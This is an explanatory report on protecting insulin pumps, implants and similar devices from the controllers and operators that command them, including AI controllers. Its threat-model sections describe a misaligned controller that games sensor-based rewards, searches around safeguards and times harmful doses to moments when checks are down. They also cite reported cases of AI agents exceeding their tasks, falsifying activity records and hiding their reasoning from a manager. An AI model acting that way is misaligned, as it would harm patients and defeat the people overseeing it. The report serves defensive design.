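# Securing implants and other safety-critical devices against the AI systems that manage them

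## How AI systems come to manage devices in the body

Implanted and body-worn medical devices treat a person continuously, often for years, by acting directly on the body. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses into the heart, an insulin pump infuses a hormone under the skin, and a nerve stimulator passes current through tissue. The actuator is the part that does the physical work, such as a pump motor, an electrode or a valve. The controller is the software that determines what the actuator does next and sends it commands. In older devices, the controller was a small fixed program inside the case. In many newer ones, it is a separate product that may run on a phone or a company's servers, and its maker can replace it long after the patient has gone home.

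The operator of a controller is whoever runs it or can change it: a manufacturer, a clinic, a cloud provider, or a firm that later buys one of them. Manufacturers used to hand a device over to a hospital, which ran it on its own network. Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a paper from the US research non-profit MITRE, that a manufacturer becomes a partial operator once some of the device runs in the cloud. The manufacturer may in turn depend on a cloud company that no medical regulator oversees. A ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

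Engineers distinguish safety, which is freedom from physical harm whatever the cause, from security, which is protection of a system against deliberate misuse. Most work on medical device security assumes that the attacker is an outsider trying to gain access. The problem is different when the controller, or the operator behind it, already has permission to send commands and sends harmful ones. Encryption doesn't help much in that case, because an encrypted and properly signed message can still contain a command for a dangerous dose.

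### The devices and their industrial relatives

A pacemaker's generator sits under the skin of the chest, with wires running into the heart. It senses the heart's own beats and paces the heart when a beat is late. An implantable defibrillator monitors for dangerously fast rhythms and can stop them with a shock. Clinicians adjust both by radio with a dedicated programming unit, and a bedside monitor commonly relays data to the manufacturer. Brain and nerve stimulators use similar hardware. Electrodes deep in the brain reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and electrodes along the spinal cord treat chronic pain. Most stimulators deliver a pattern a clinician has chosen, though some newer models adjust the current in response to brain signals they record.

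Insulin pumps are worn outside the body and deliver insulin through a thin tube or needle under the skin. They are the clearest example of a device that receives commands from a separate controller.

Chemical plants and refineries have used a similar design for decades. A control system reads temperatures and pressures and adjusts the valves. A well-designed plant also has a separate shutdown system, with its own sensors, simple logic and valves, that stops the process when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the control system is doing.

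An industrial plant can usually be made safe by shutting it down, but a medical device often cannot safely stop. A patient whose heart depends on a pacemaker may not survive if pacing ends, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. A medical device therefore needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour it adopts when its controller is lost, rejected or switched off, and that fallback normally has to keep treating the patient.

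### The path of one command

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Going hours with too little insulin causes acid to build up in the blood, and too much can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses. A person or software has to keep adjusting both.

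In the Omnipod 5, a system from the US company Insulet, an algorithm decides how much insulin to deliver. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the latest version in December 2025 and published a description of how it works (FDA, 2025). A glucose sensor from another company sits under the skin and sends its reading to the controller over Bluetooth. The controller predicts where glucose is heading and calculates a very small bolus or a pause. The pump's device interface receives the command, has it carried out and returns a confirmation. To deliver a bolus, the actuator pushes the insulin into the body. The cycle repeats when a new reading arrives, typically after five minutes.

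That cycle is a closed loop because sensor readings determine each action without a person approving it. If the user switches the algorithm off, the pump follows a basal programme that the user has set.

The actuator can have faults of its own, such as a blocked or leaking tube, so the dose received can differ from the dose commanded. Some pumps measure how much fluid they move. Innolitics' clearance database describes one from DEKA, whose disposable cassette combines tiny valves, a pump chamber, an insulin reservoir and a chamber for measuring volume acoustically.

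US rules treat the pump and the dosing controller as separate products. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) defines the pump (ACE pump) as a device that can receive, execute and confirm commands from an outside dosing system. The pump must also keep therapy safe if it loses contact with that system. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) defines the controller as a product that calculates doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them. Unless FDA accepts an alternative, the controller may command only cleared ACE pumps and take glucose readings only from cleared sensors. Both products must record commands and confirmations.

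Each order also contains a table of the risks that FDA identified. The tables cover insecure transmission, latent software flaws, lost connections and conflicting commands. Neither table lists misuse of authority by a controller or operator. The closest entry is "inappropriate drug delivery", which FDA addresses with clinical data, software testing, user training and labelling, which are remedies for a controller that performs badly.

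A pump and its dosing algorithm can count as separate products even when one company makes both and they share a device. The twiist system combines a DEKA pump with an algorithm from a different organisation, Tidepool. Insulet, however, makes both parts of the Omnipod 5, and the algorithm that doses in automated mode runs on the pump itself. FDA describes the two parts as functionally independent, but the boundary between them lies within the software of a single disposable unit. Anyone judging whether a pump could reject its controller's commands would have to find out where that boundary lies in the specific product, because the regulatory category doesn't specify it.

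### Four degrees of authority

How much harm a controller could do depends heavily on what it may do without a person's approval. A controller has the least freedom when it only gives advice. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) examines products including d-Nav, an app that calculates insulin doses using reinforcement learning, a method that trains software through trial and reward. A person still has to take the dose, but this safeguard depends on the person's attention, and someone who has followed two hundred sensible recommendations will probably follow the next one too.

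A controller with authority over settings changes the numbers that a simpler program follows, such as a pacing rate, a stimulation strength or a glucose target, rather than ordering individual doses. On the Omnipod 5, for example, the user can set the glucose target anywhere from 100 to 150 mg/dL. Such a change is easy to overlook because it looks small, but it affects every dose until somebody changes it back.

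A closed-loop device acts without a person involved in each decision. Its controller responds as fast as sensor readings arrive, including while the patient sleeps, so any safeguard that stops a bad command before it affects the body has to be automatic.

The power to change the device's software is the broadest authority because it includes all the others. A harmless example is the Omnipod 5 update of December 2025, which lowered the lowest available glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL and changed an alert so that users could stay in automated mode after acknowledging it. That one update changed both a limit on the settings and a condition for handing control back to the user. Insulet delivers such updates over the air. The FDA's controller rule requires a mechanism for updating the controller's software, which is reasonable because someone must be able to fix the software's flaws.

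In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content (FDA 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the proposed framework rates a function by how strongly it directs its user towards an action, or whether it takes the action by itself, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. This scale works well for advice and closed-loop control, but less well for the power to rewrite software, because an update can move a product from one end of the scale to the other.

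### How far AI has come

The dosing controllers that patients use are mostly conventional. Mitra and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, none of the automated insulin systems on the market used machine learning. Several, including the Omnipod 5, use model predictive control. At each step, the software uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different dosing plans and picks the best one. It delivers only the first dose of that plan, then recalculates at the next reading. Mitra and colleagues expect these algorithms to incorporate machine learning soon.

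FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is a fair sign of how widely medicine has taken up AI, but a poor guide to how much of that AI controls an actuator. Chase and colleagues report 1,357 entries at 30 September 2025, including 1,039 in radiology, about three quarters of the total, and 130 cardiovascular devices. The list had grown to 1,614 entries by the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Most of the products on it help someone read an image. FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, so a conventional algorithm that directly controls a pump may not appear on it.

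Language models are rarer still. In the MITRE interviews with manufacturers and hospitals, Chase and colleagues found little use of them inside devices and much caution about giving any AI a direct part in treatment. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. AI can also reach a device less visibly, through code it wrote for the manufacturer. The interviews didn't cover this, so it is unclear how common it is.

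### A language model at the pump

Research systems are more advanced than those on the market. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026), a language model proposed insulin doses in a simulator, and a fixed safety layer checked each one. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) went further and had general-purpose language models run a simulated pump as agents, which could use tools and kept their own records. No patients took part, and every glucose value came from a mathematical model of the body.

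The test consisted of 212 tasks built from 32 scenarios, each lasting 72 simulated hours. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, with cancelled meals, long exercise, illness, leaking tubes and sensors that read too high. The agent saw sensor readings, the state of the pump and its own past actions, but received no information about meals. It could give boluses, change the basal rate, ask for a fingerstick test, replace the tubing or wait. It decided once an hour, with up to six extra decisions a day when something happened. The main comparison was with OpenAPS, an open-source closed-loop controller that decided every 15 minutes.

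The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines three parts:

score = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × low-glucose subscore + 0.15 × variability subscore

Time in range is the percentage of time that true glucose stayed between about 72 and 144 mg/dL, a tighter band than the usual 70 to 180. The low-glucose subscore is 100 if glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL and drops to zero if glucose was below that level 15% of the time. The variability subscore falls as the standard deviation of glucose rises from 18 to 108 mg/dL.

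| Controller | Decides every | Score | Time in range | Low glucose | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 77.5 |
| Agent, GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Agent, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| Agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
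| Agent, GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 79.2 |

One model of five beat OpenAPS, but by only 2.3 points, mostly because of time in range. When Li and colleagues shortened the OpenAPS interval from 30 minutes to 15, its score rose by 2.8 points, more than the agent's lead, and they didn't test shorter intervals on the full set of tasks. A closed-loop controller in real use would typically act on every new reading. However, OpenAPS scored only 63.2 when it decided hourly, as the agent did. In three further cases, the agent beat a background controller that was built on the OpenAPS core and ran every five minutes. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but they make it hard to dismiss the result as an artefact of timing.

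Language models are attractive because they can use information a conventional controller has no field for. In a scenario with a leaking infusion site, the agent scored 55.2 from device data alone and 98.4 when it also received meal reports and descriptions of events in ordinary language. Each score comes from a single run, though the gap is very large. Over seven simulated days, carrying notes from one day to the next raised the agent's average score from 71.1 to 74.4, and adding a review and a plan each evening raised it to 78.7, with the underlying model unchanged. Such notes complicate the four degrees of authority, because a controller that rewrites its own notes changes how it will dose next week without anyone updating the software.

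The agent also failed at a task in which a simulated teenage girl had a recurring leak and a sensor that sometimes read too high. It replaced the tubing once, nearly 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery recovered. When the leak returned on the second and third days, the agent did not replace the tubing again. It attributed the high readings to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 boluses in three days, and the pump's interface rejected one for coming too soon after the last. Glucose was in range 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS, though it never fell too low.

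Simulation can count as evidence, as it did when FDA accepted a simulated trial in support of Insulet's new glucose target. But that was a change of 10 mg/dL to an algorithm with a real-world record to compare against, and no such record exists for a language model in charge of a pump. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their simulator and real physiology limits what can be concluded about patients from their results. For the future, they suggest combining a conventional controller that makes frequent small adjustments with an agent that intervenes less often with doses and device actions. In the version they tested, a temporary basal rate set by the agent overrides the conventional controller until the rate expires or the agent cancels it.

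## Deciding who the adversary is and what it can do

A designer who lets a language model override a conventional pump controller is assuming something about how the model might go wrong. A threat model puts such assumptions in writing. It describes a system, lists the ways someone or something could cause harm through it, and records what the designer will do about each. The FDA-sponsored *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), from MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), organises the work around four questions: what the system is, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. People usually answer these questions with an outside attacker in mind, but they work just as well when the potential source of harm is the system controlling the device.

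### Moving the trust boundary

The main change is to the threat model's diagram, which shows the parts of a system, the data that flows between them, and the trust boundaries. A guide from Tufts University describes trust boundaries as lines between areas with different levels of trust. Messages that cross a boundary often need extra checks. If a manufacturer draws one boundary around its whole product, the controller, the cloud service and the pump are all on the trusted side. To model an untrusted controller, the designer draws the boundary between the controller and the part of the device that drives the actuator.

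The playbook's main example is a fictional ankle monitor for people at risk of a stroke. The patient wears the monitor at night. A phone app collects the readings and uploads them daily to a cloud service, where an algorithm analyses them for the patient's doctor. The app can also update the monitor's built-in software, erase its stored data and restore its factory settings.

If the app and the cloud service are untrusted, their ordinary functions become possible sources of harm, even without a break-in. A conventional threat model would treat them mainly as things to protect. The algorithm could report a low risk of stroke when the readings show a high one. The monitor stores up to two weeks of data, so a suspicious doctor might check the analysis against the original readings, but the app can erase them. The monitor has no actuator, so it can't injure anyone directly, but a false report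 could keep a patient from getting treatment that would have prevented a stroke.

For every connection that crosses the new boundary, the designer then asks what the other side can read, command, alter and wait for. The answers have to cover the update server as well as the dosing software. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023; current edition 2026) counted update servers as part of a medical device system and warned that a threat to any part could compromise the device. According to the trade publication 24x7, FDA's guidance also recommends that manufacturers document a "multi-patient harm" view of their system, which is very important when one controller serves thousands of people.

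The designer can eliminate, reduce or accept each threat, or transfer it to somebody else. MITRE and MDIC discuss all four options. Transfer needs particular care here, because a contract that makes the operator responsible for a risk offers little protection if the operator is its source.

### Five adversaries

"The controller can't be trusted" can describe at least five situations, and the answers to the four questions about access differ among them. The table's entries for each controller apply when it has closed-loop authority over a device such as an insulin pump.

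| Adversary | Can read | Can command | Can alter | Can wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controller that errs | Sensor readings, device state and its own history, any of which may be wrong | Anything its permissions allow | Its own settings and notes, by mistake | Nothing; harm comes when the inputs happen to fall badly |
| A controller that an outsider has taken over | The same data, plus whatever the outsider has learned elsewhere | Anything the controller may command | Reports and logs, and possibly training data or software | A moment the outsider chooses, until someone discovers the intrusion |
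| A controller that pursues aims its operator did not intend | The same data, plus anything its tools can reach | Anything its permissions allow, and requests for more | Its notes and reports, and possibly the records people use to judge it | A state in which the action serves the aim, or in which nobody is checking |
| An operator who means harm or is coerced | Records of every patient on the service | Anything, to one patient or all of them | The controller, its limits, the device's software and any logs on its servers | A particular patient, a political event or a software release |
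| An operator who withdraws or changes the service | Usage, costs and contract terms | Nothing needed; silence can be enough | Features, prices, support dates and software versions | The end of a contract, a sale or a bankruptcy |

Error is the most familiar of these, but AI makes it harder to investigate. Chase and colleagues note that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. An engineer who recreates the conditions that led to a wrong dose may therefore see the system give the correct dose, and may never be sure that a repair worked.

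An outsider can take over a controller without touching the device or breaking into the live service, for example by corrupting the data the algorithm learns from. As Chase and colleagues point out, the fault then reaches every deployed copy as part of a legitimate release. At the pump, the result looks much the same as an unintentional error.

A controller can harm a patient without any outside attacker if it has aims its designers did not intend. It can acquire such aims when its designers reward something close to what they want but not quite the same. If they score it on sensor readings, for example, training may favour actions that make the readings look good even when the patient is no better off. AI researchers call this mismatch misalignment. Unlike a controller that only makes ordinary errors, a misaligned one can search for ways around a safeguard, so blocking one harmful action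 may lead it to another.

The hostile operator has the most power because it usually controls updates. An operator consists of many people, and the device would treat a single employee with a signing key, a management team acting on a government order, and a new owner with different interests as the same legitimate source. Real disputes over operators' power are better covered under the question of who should control updates, but a threat model should at least identify who could act alone.

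An operator may withdraw its service without breaking any rule or wishing anyone harm. Companies go bankrupt, drop products and change their terms while patients still have the implants. Chase and colleagues found that the end of a product's service life didn't come up in any of their interviews about AI, and that commonly used descriptions of the AI lifecycle barely cover it. This gap is serious when a device needs someone else's server to deliver the next dose.

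### When every check passes

The hardest command for a device to handle is a harmful one that is correctly authenticated and within the sender's permissions. Authentication establishes who sent a command and authorisation establishes whether that sender may give it, but neither establishes whether the command is good for this patient at this moment. The same insulin bolus command can suit someone who has just eaten and be dangerous for someone who has already had insulin for the meal.

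The simulated girl with the leaking tube is a mild example. Her pump's interface accepted nearly all of the agent's boluses because they broke no rule. Detecting the problem would have required information about the leak, which the commands did not contain.

Standard methods can miss this case. The playbook uses STRIDE, a checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. When a legitimate controller uses its authority to order too much insulin, it hasn't impersonated anyone, altered a message in transit or gained a new privilege. The overdose doesn't fit comfortably under any of the six headings, so it is worth adding a seventh for the misuse of granted authority.

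The threat model should list withholding treatment separately because a maximum dose limit does not prevent it. Pausing insulin is a normal and often life-saving command in a closed-loop system, but it becomes dangerous if the controller repeats it for long enough. A controller can also withhold treatment by failing to send a command, which leaves nothing in the command log to investigate. Delays can harm patients across a whole hospital, too. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack in Germany that forced a hospital to divert patients.

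False reports can cause harm even if every dose the controller delivers is correct. The controller might tell a patient that it delivered insulin when it didn't, suppress an alarm, or give a doctor a misleading history. The doctor may then change the treatment in good faith, and the harmful order will be in the doctor's name. The pump and the controller must each keep records, so an investigator can compare the two, but the comparison is much less useful if the operator can rewrite both.

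### Borrowing from personnel security

Organisations have long experience of trusted people who turn out to be dangerous. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that some of this experience applies to AI. Martin used to run the UK government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

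The insider framework classifies insiders by how deliberately they act, how far someone outside directs them, how well they conceal their actions, when they become dangerous and how much access they have. For devices, the first two traits distinguish most of the five adversaries. An erring controller acts neither deliberately nor under outside direction, while a hijacked one acts under outside direction. The operator who withdraws a service fits the framework badly, because a company that ends a product on the date in its contract may have betrayed nobody. Someone who relied on the framework alone could overlook this case, even though the patient still loses treatment.

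Experience with human insiders is most useful on the question of timing. Most known insiders became active after they joined, so vetting them beforehand would not have caught them. Martin and Mercer compare this vetting with testing an AI system before deployment, and warn that upgrades may receive less scrutiny than the original product. Like a background check, a regulator's clearance is evidence about the controller as it was when examined, and an update or a change in the controller's stored notes can make it out of date.

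People may trust a system more when it is usually right, and so miss a rare but serious falsehood. Closed-loop control is especially exposed to this risk because its appeal is that the patient can stop checking.

Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the argument has limits. Many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them even for people, and researchers know much less about how AI systems behave over time. The practices offer good questions, but it would be a mistake to treat one as proven for AI when nobody has properly tested it on employees.

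### Where the comparison with people fails

Speed is an obvious difference between an AI controller and hospital staff. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for each patient, or 2.88 million a day for 10,000 patients. A hospital can ask a second nurse to check an infusion, but no staff could review decisions at that rate. If a colleague noticed something odd, the controller might make another half million decisions before they reported it.

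Martin and Mercer list the limited ability of most AI systems to act on physical objects as a point in the systems' favour. This point does not apply to a pump or a pacemaker, because the manufacturer has already connected the software to an actuator.

Copies are a bigger problem, and the personnel literature has no real equivalent for them. Copies of one controller share the same flaws, so a pattern of readings that triggers a dangerous response in one will probably do so in the rest. Ten thousand employees, by contrast, would be extremely unlikely to all turn harmful on the same night, because they differ in character, loyalty and circumstances. Copying also undermines the rule that two people must approve a dangerous action, since approval from two copies of a model is closer to one person signing twice. Martin and Mercer propose that language models from different vendors check each other's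 outputs, which should help, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

A model that manages many patients can also harm each of them slightly. Slightly worse glucose control in thousands of people might not alarm any individual doctor, because people with diabetes have bad weeks anyway. Only someone with access to the whole group's data, usually the operator, could see the pattern. The multi-patient view in a threat model should therefore cover slow, widespread harm as well as sudden failure in all patients.

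Some differences help the defender. Engineers can run a controller through a million simulated night shifts, which nobody can do with a job applicant. But good conduct in testing is weaker evidence if the software can distinguish a test from real use. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave maliciously but covertly, and later safety training neither exposed nor removed the behaviour.

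Deterrence transfers poorly from human insiders to AI systems. Organisations discourage human insiders partly by making them feel that someone will catch them, and courts can punish those who are caught. It is unclear what fear of being caught, or punishment, would mean for a dosing model. The operator's staff and directors can still face consequences, so deterrence remains useful against people who misuse a controller.

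### Is this worth planning for?

Recent evidence gives reason to take AI insiders seriously as adversaries. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI joined an attack on another company. It also found that agents did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that some falsified parts of their activity records. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run.

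Those systems were general-purpose models with tools, and none was dosing a patient. The algorithms in today's insulin pumps have no comparable ability to plan or deceive. The evidence applies more directly to the kind of language models that researchers have begun to put in charge of simulated pumps. It also applies to AI agents that an operator might use to write code, manage servers or prepare updates, even if the pump's dosing algorithm is conventional. The list of what such agents can read and alter should include anything they could plausibly reach, because they may be able to exceed their official permissions.

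Coordination between AI systems is also less speculative than it was in 2025, when Martin and Mercer wrote that these systems generally didn't interact unless people set them up as teams. A threat model that still assumes copies of an AI system will act independently should include a reason for that assumption.

There are good reasons for restraint in treating the AI as an adversary. No AI is publicly known to have deliberately harmed a patient through a medical device, and few devices give modern AI the opportunity. Manufacturers and hospitals told Chase and colleagues that they often couldn't see where AI's benefits would outweigh its risks. Any mechanism that can block a harmful command can also block one that the patient needs, and engineers who spend months on an unlikely adversary have less time for ordinary software faults.

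Martin and Mercer warn that organisations often mistake a lack of evidence of insiders for a lack of insiders, since capable ones hide. The warning fairly applies to the lack of known cases here, particularly because a harmful but permitted dose would look like a poorly controlled condition. But on its own it would justify almost any precaution, because no period without known incidents could count against it.

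A better argument is that devices last a long time. Hospitals and patients may keep using a device after its maker stops supporting it, and Chase and colleagues note, in a discussion of encryption, that changing some implants would take a medical procedure. An implant designed around today's simple controller may be controlled by a very different one in eight years, when it will be too late to add a physical limit.

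Designers already have good reason to prepare for error, hijacking and the loss of a service, regardless of any predictions about AI. Most of the boundaries that protect against these problems would also restrain a misaligned controller. Planning for unintended aims mainly adds the work of asking whether the controller could notice a safeguard, influence it or wait for it to fail.

### Does intent matter?

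A safety engineer might reasonably object that this sorting of motives is unnecessary, because an overdose does the same damage whatever led to it. A good cap on insulin stops both miscalculated and malicious doses, so the engineer can build one without first establishing intent. Intent is also difficult to establish in software. In one experiment that Martin and Mercer describe, a language model acting as a stock trader used an inside tip and hid its reasons from its manager. They point out that one can explain this without supposing that the model intended to deceive in the way a person would.

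This is right about the cap, but it doesn't extend to the statistics that engineers use to show that a cap is reliable enough. Those statistics normally treat dangerous combinations of events as coincidences. The probability of harm in any interval is:

P(harm) = P(safeguard is down) × P(dangerous command, given that the safeguard is down)

Suppose, for illustration, that a fault disables a pump's cap in one five-minute interval out of 10,000, and that the controller mistakenly orders a dangerous dose equally often. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in 100 million intervals, or about once in 950 years for one patient.

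If a controller can detect when the cap is down and sends the dangerous dose only then, the second probability rises from one in 10,000 to one. The expected wait for an overdose falls to 10,000 intervals, or about five weeks. Across 10,000 patients, an accidental overdose would occur about every five weeks, which is already unacceptable. A hostile controller monitoring the same patients would find, on average, one unprotected patient in every interval.

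Failure statistics give little weight to rare states, but an adversary looks for those states. Martin and Mercer make a similar point about human insiders, who adapt to the defender's actions. Intent therefore affects the evidence a designer should demand for a safeguard more than it affects the choice of safeguard. A low failure rate is useful evidence that a safeguard protects against error, but if the controller is an adversary, the designer also needs to know whether it can detect or cause the safeguard's failure.

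Intent matters again after an incident. If a controller made a mistake, the operator should usually diagnose it and send a correction. But if the operator is hostile or has lost control of its own systems, the correction will arrive with a valid signature through the same channel as the harmful command.

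## Learning from published vulnerabilities in implants and pumps

Researchers have published security flaws in implants and drug pumps since at least 2008. Nearly all of this work is about outside attackers, who aren't authorized to send the device anything, but it is still the best public evidence on how real devices handle harmful commands. Anyone securing a device against its own controller can use it to see which protections manufacturers built and where they put them.

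In the US, a researcher who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could exploit, usually reports it to the manufacturer or to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA then publishes an advisory that lists the affected models, the possible consequences and any remedy. The FDA sometimes adds a notice for patients and doctors about whether to keep using the device.

### The 2008 defibrillator study

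An early case involved an implantable defibrillator that reached the US market in 2003. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, worked out enough of its radio communication to carry out several attacks. According to a summary by Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008) in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, an attacker could obtain the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off therapies, and induce fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping properly.

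In slides from 2009, Halperin and colleagues distinguished attackers who had a commercial programmer, the unit that clinics use to adjust the implant, from attackers who didn't. Of the attackers in the study, one with a programmer is most like a hostile controller, because the equipment is genuine and the implant is designed to accept its commands.

The study also looked at defences, which are harder to add to an implant than to a laptop. Encryption and identity checks use power, and replacing an implant's battery usually means surgery, so the researchers designed defences that used no battery power. They didn't want to frighten anyone out of treatment. In answers quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Medical Devices*, they rated the risk to patients as low and said they knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. They said an attacker would need malicious intent and technical sophistication, among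 other things. Manufacturers and regulators were still giving similar reasons for reassurance more than a decade later.

### Devices that took commands from strangers

In 2015 the researcher Billy Rios found a way to take remote control of Hospira's Symbiq, a hospital pump that delivers drugs into a vein. CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015) classed the flaw as an exposed dangerous function, which an attacker could exploit in combination with flaws already known. According to the American Hospital Association (2015), an attacker could change the dose through the hospital's network, so they did not have to be near the patient.

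CISA suggested disconnecting the pumps from the network to keep attackers out, but warned that staff would then have to update every pump's drug library by hand. These libraries, which are stored lists of drugs and dose limits, normally reached the pumps over the network. Manual updates are slow and prone to entry errors, so disconnecting a pump made its dose limits less reliable.

An independent research firm then found vulnerabilities in St. Jude Medical's heart implants in 2016, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity*, which lists the agency's alerts since 2013. Morris (2017) reported in *465,000 Pacemakers Recalled on Hacking Fears* that Abbott, which acquired St. Jude, released new firmware (the software built into a device) in August 2017 for pacemakers that hackers could otherwise reprogram. With the new firmware, a pacemaker requires authorisation from any equipment that tries to communicate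 with it. Abbott released a further update in April 2018 for other implanted heart devices.

The recall of 465,000 pacemakers in the US called for a security update, and patients could keep their devices. The update took about three minutes and required a visit in person (American Hospital Association, 2017). Updating all 465,000 would take roughly 23,000 hours of clinic time, not counting travel or waiting. Requiring a visit makes security flaws slow to fix, but it also prevents anyone from using the same route to rewrite every pacemaker in the country overnight.

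Medtronic's implanted defibrillators had the least protection. They communicated with clinic programmers and patients' home monitors over a radio link that had no encryption, authentication or authorisation, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019). An unauthorised person might be able to manipulate the implant, the monitor or the programmer, and doctors had no setting to turn the link off. The Star Tribune's *750,000 Medtronic defibrillators vulnerable to hacking* (2019) put the number of affected heart devices at up to 750,000.

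Medtronic released updates for groups of models between January 2020 and June 2021, and each implant received its update at the patient's next clinic visit. In its security bulletin, Medtronic (2019) said it had reduced the attack surface (the functions an attacker could reach) and shortened the time the link was active. The bulletin mentions no new authentication and lists no update for several affected families, including Concerto, Secura and Virtuoso. Patients with those implants presumably still depend on the link being hard to reach.

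In June 2019, the FDA warned about certain MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps, another Medtronic product, and recommended that patients replace them. Some patients didn't want to because they had connected older pumps to home-built closed loops. They owned these pumps because of the unlocked command interface, which was a security flaw for most users.

### Accessories that the device already trusted

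A device can check the sender of every command and still obey a harmful one if someone has taken over the programmer or monitor that sends it. In January 2017, the US government warned about the Merlin@home, a transmitter kept in patients' homes that relayed data from their St. Jude implants. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that flaws in the transmitter could affect the implants. St. Jude fixed some of the flaws that month, according to SecurityWeek, seven months before its pacemakers got their own firmware update.

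In September 2022, FDA warned that MiniMed 600 series insulin pumps were vulnerable during pairing, when a user connects the pump to its other components. Someone nearby at that time could gain access and cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. Pairing determines which equipment the pump will accept, so a controller that takes part in it may be able to influence what else gets connected. A designer who distrusts the controller should therefore examine this step closely.

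Medtronic's home monitors have a longer history of reported vulnerabilities. In July 2025, CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* covered every version of two models. An attacker could compromise the monitor, read sensitive data and change how it worked. FDA had named both models in its 2019 notice about the radio link, and one had its own advisory from 2018. CISA (2026) updated the 2018 and 2025 advisories in May 2026. A monitor sends alerts to the doctor but doesn't pace or shock the heart, so someone who tampered with it might be able to hide a problem while the implant itself worked properly.

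These cases resemble the problem of an untrusted controller more closely than the open radio links do. The manufacturer had placed the accessory inside the trust boundary and given it a legitimate function. An AI controller is in the same position but has far more authority, and it can send a harmful command without an attacker compromising it first.

### Safety limits that gave way to a credential

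The FL-100 is a headset for treating depression at home. It passes a weak direct current through the scalp to the brain, normally 2 milliamps for 30 minutes. It had more than 55,000 users in January 2026, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm that advises its maker, Flow Neuroscience.

CISA published advisory ICSMA-26-225-01 about the headset on 13 August 2026, and Blue Goat Cyber's *Flow Neuroscience FL-100* reproduces it in full. An attacker within Bluetooth range could change the stimulation and override safety limits. This was possible because every unit had a built-in, undocumented credential authorised to bypass authentication, according to *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* (2026), the entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A credential is secret data, such as a password or key, that gives its holder access.

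The earlier vulnerabilities mostly let a stranger do what a doctor or patient could do. With the FL-100, a stranger could exceed the limits meant to keep stimulation safe, because one credential was enough to defeat both the headset's authentication and those limits.

The advisory doesn't identify the limits in question. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), which accompanied the headset's US approval, outlines what each part of the product does. The phone app starts and pauses sessions and tracks use to keep the patient within daily and weekly limits. Clinicians can set the stimulation parameters through a web platform, which a central server connects to the app. At least some of the limits therefore depend on software outside the headset, and those limits offer little protection if that software, or the company that runs it, is the adversary.

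FDA approved the headset on 8 December 2025, eight months before the advisory, and reported that the software and cybersecurity documents were adequate. The summary lists the device's software as the app, the clinic platform and the server, but omits the headset's own firmware, which Flow later had to repair. The review may have covered more than the short summary suggests, but the summary provides no evidence about the component that failed. The manufacturer also checked during production that each headset generated 2 ± 0.05 milliamps. That is useful evidence about normal treatment, but it doesn't establish the maximum current the hardware could deliver if software commanded it.

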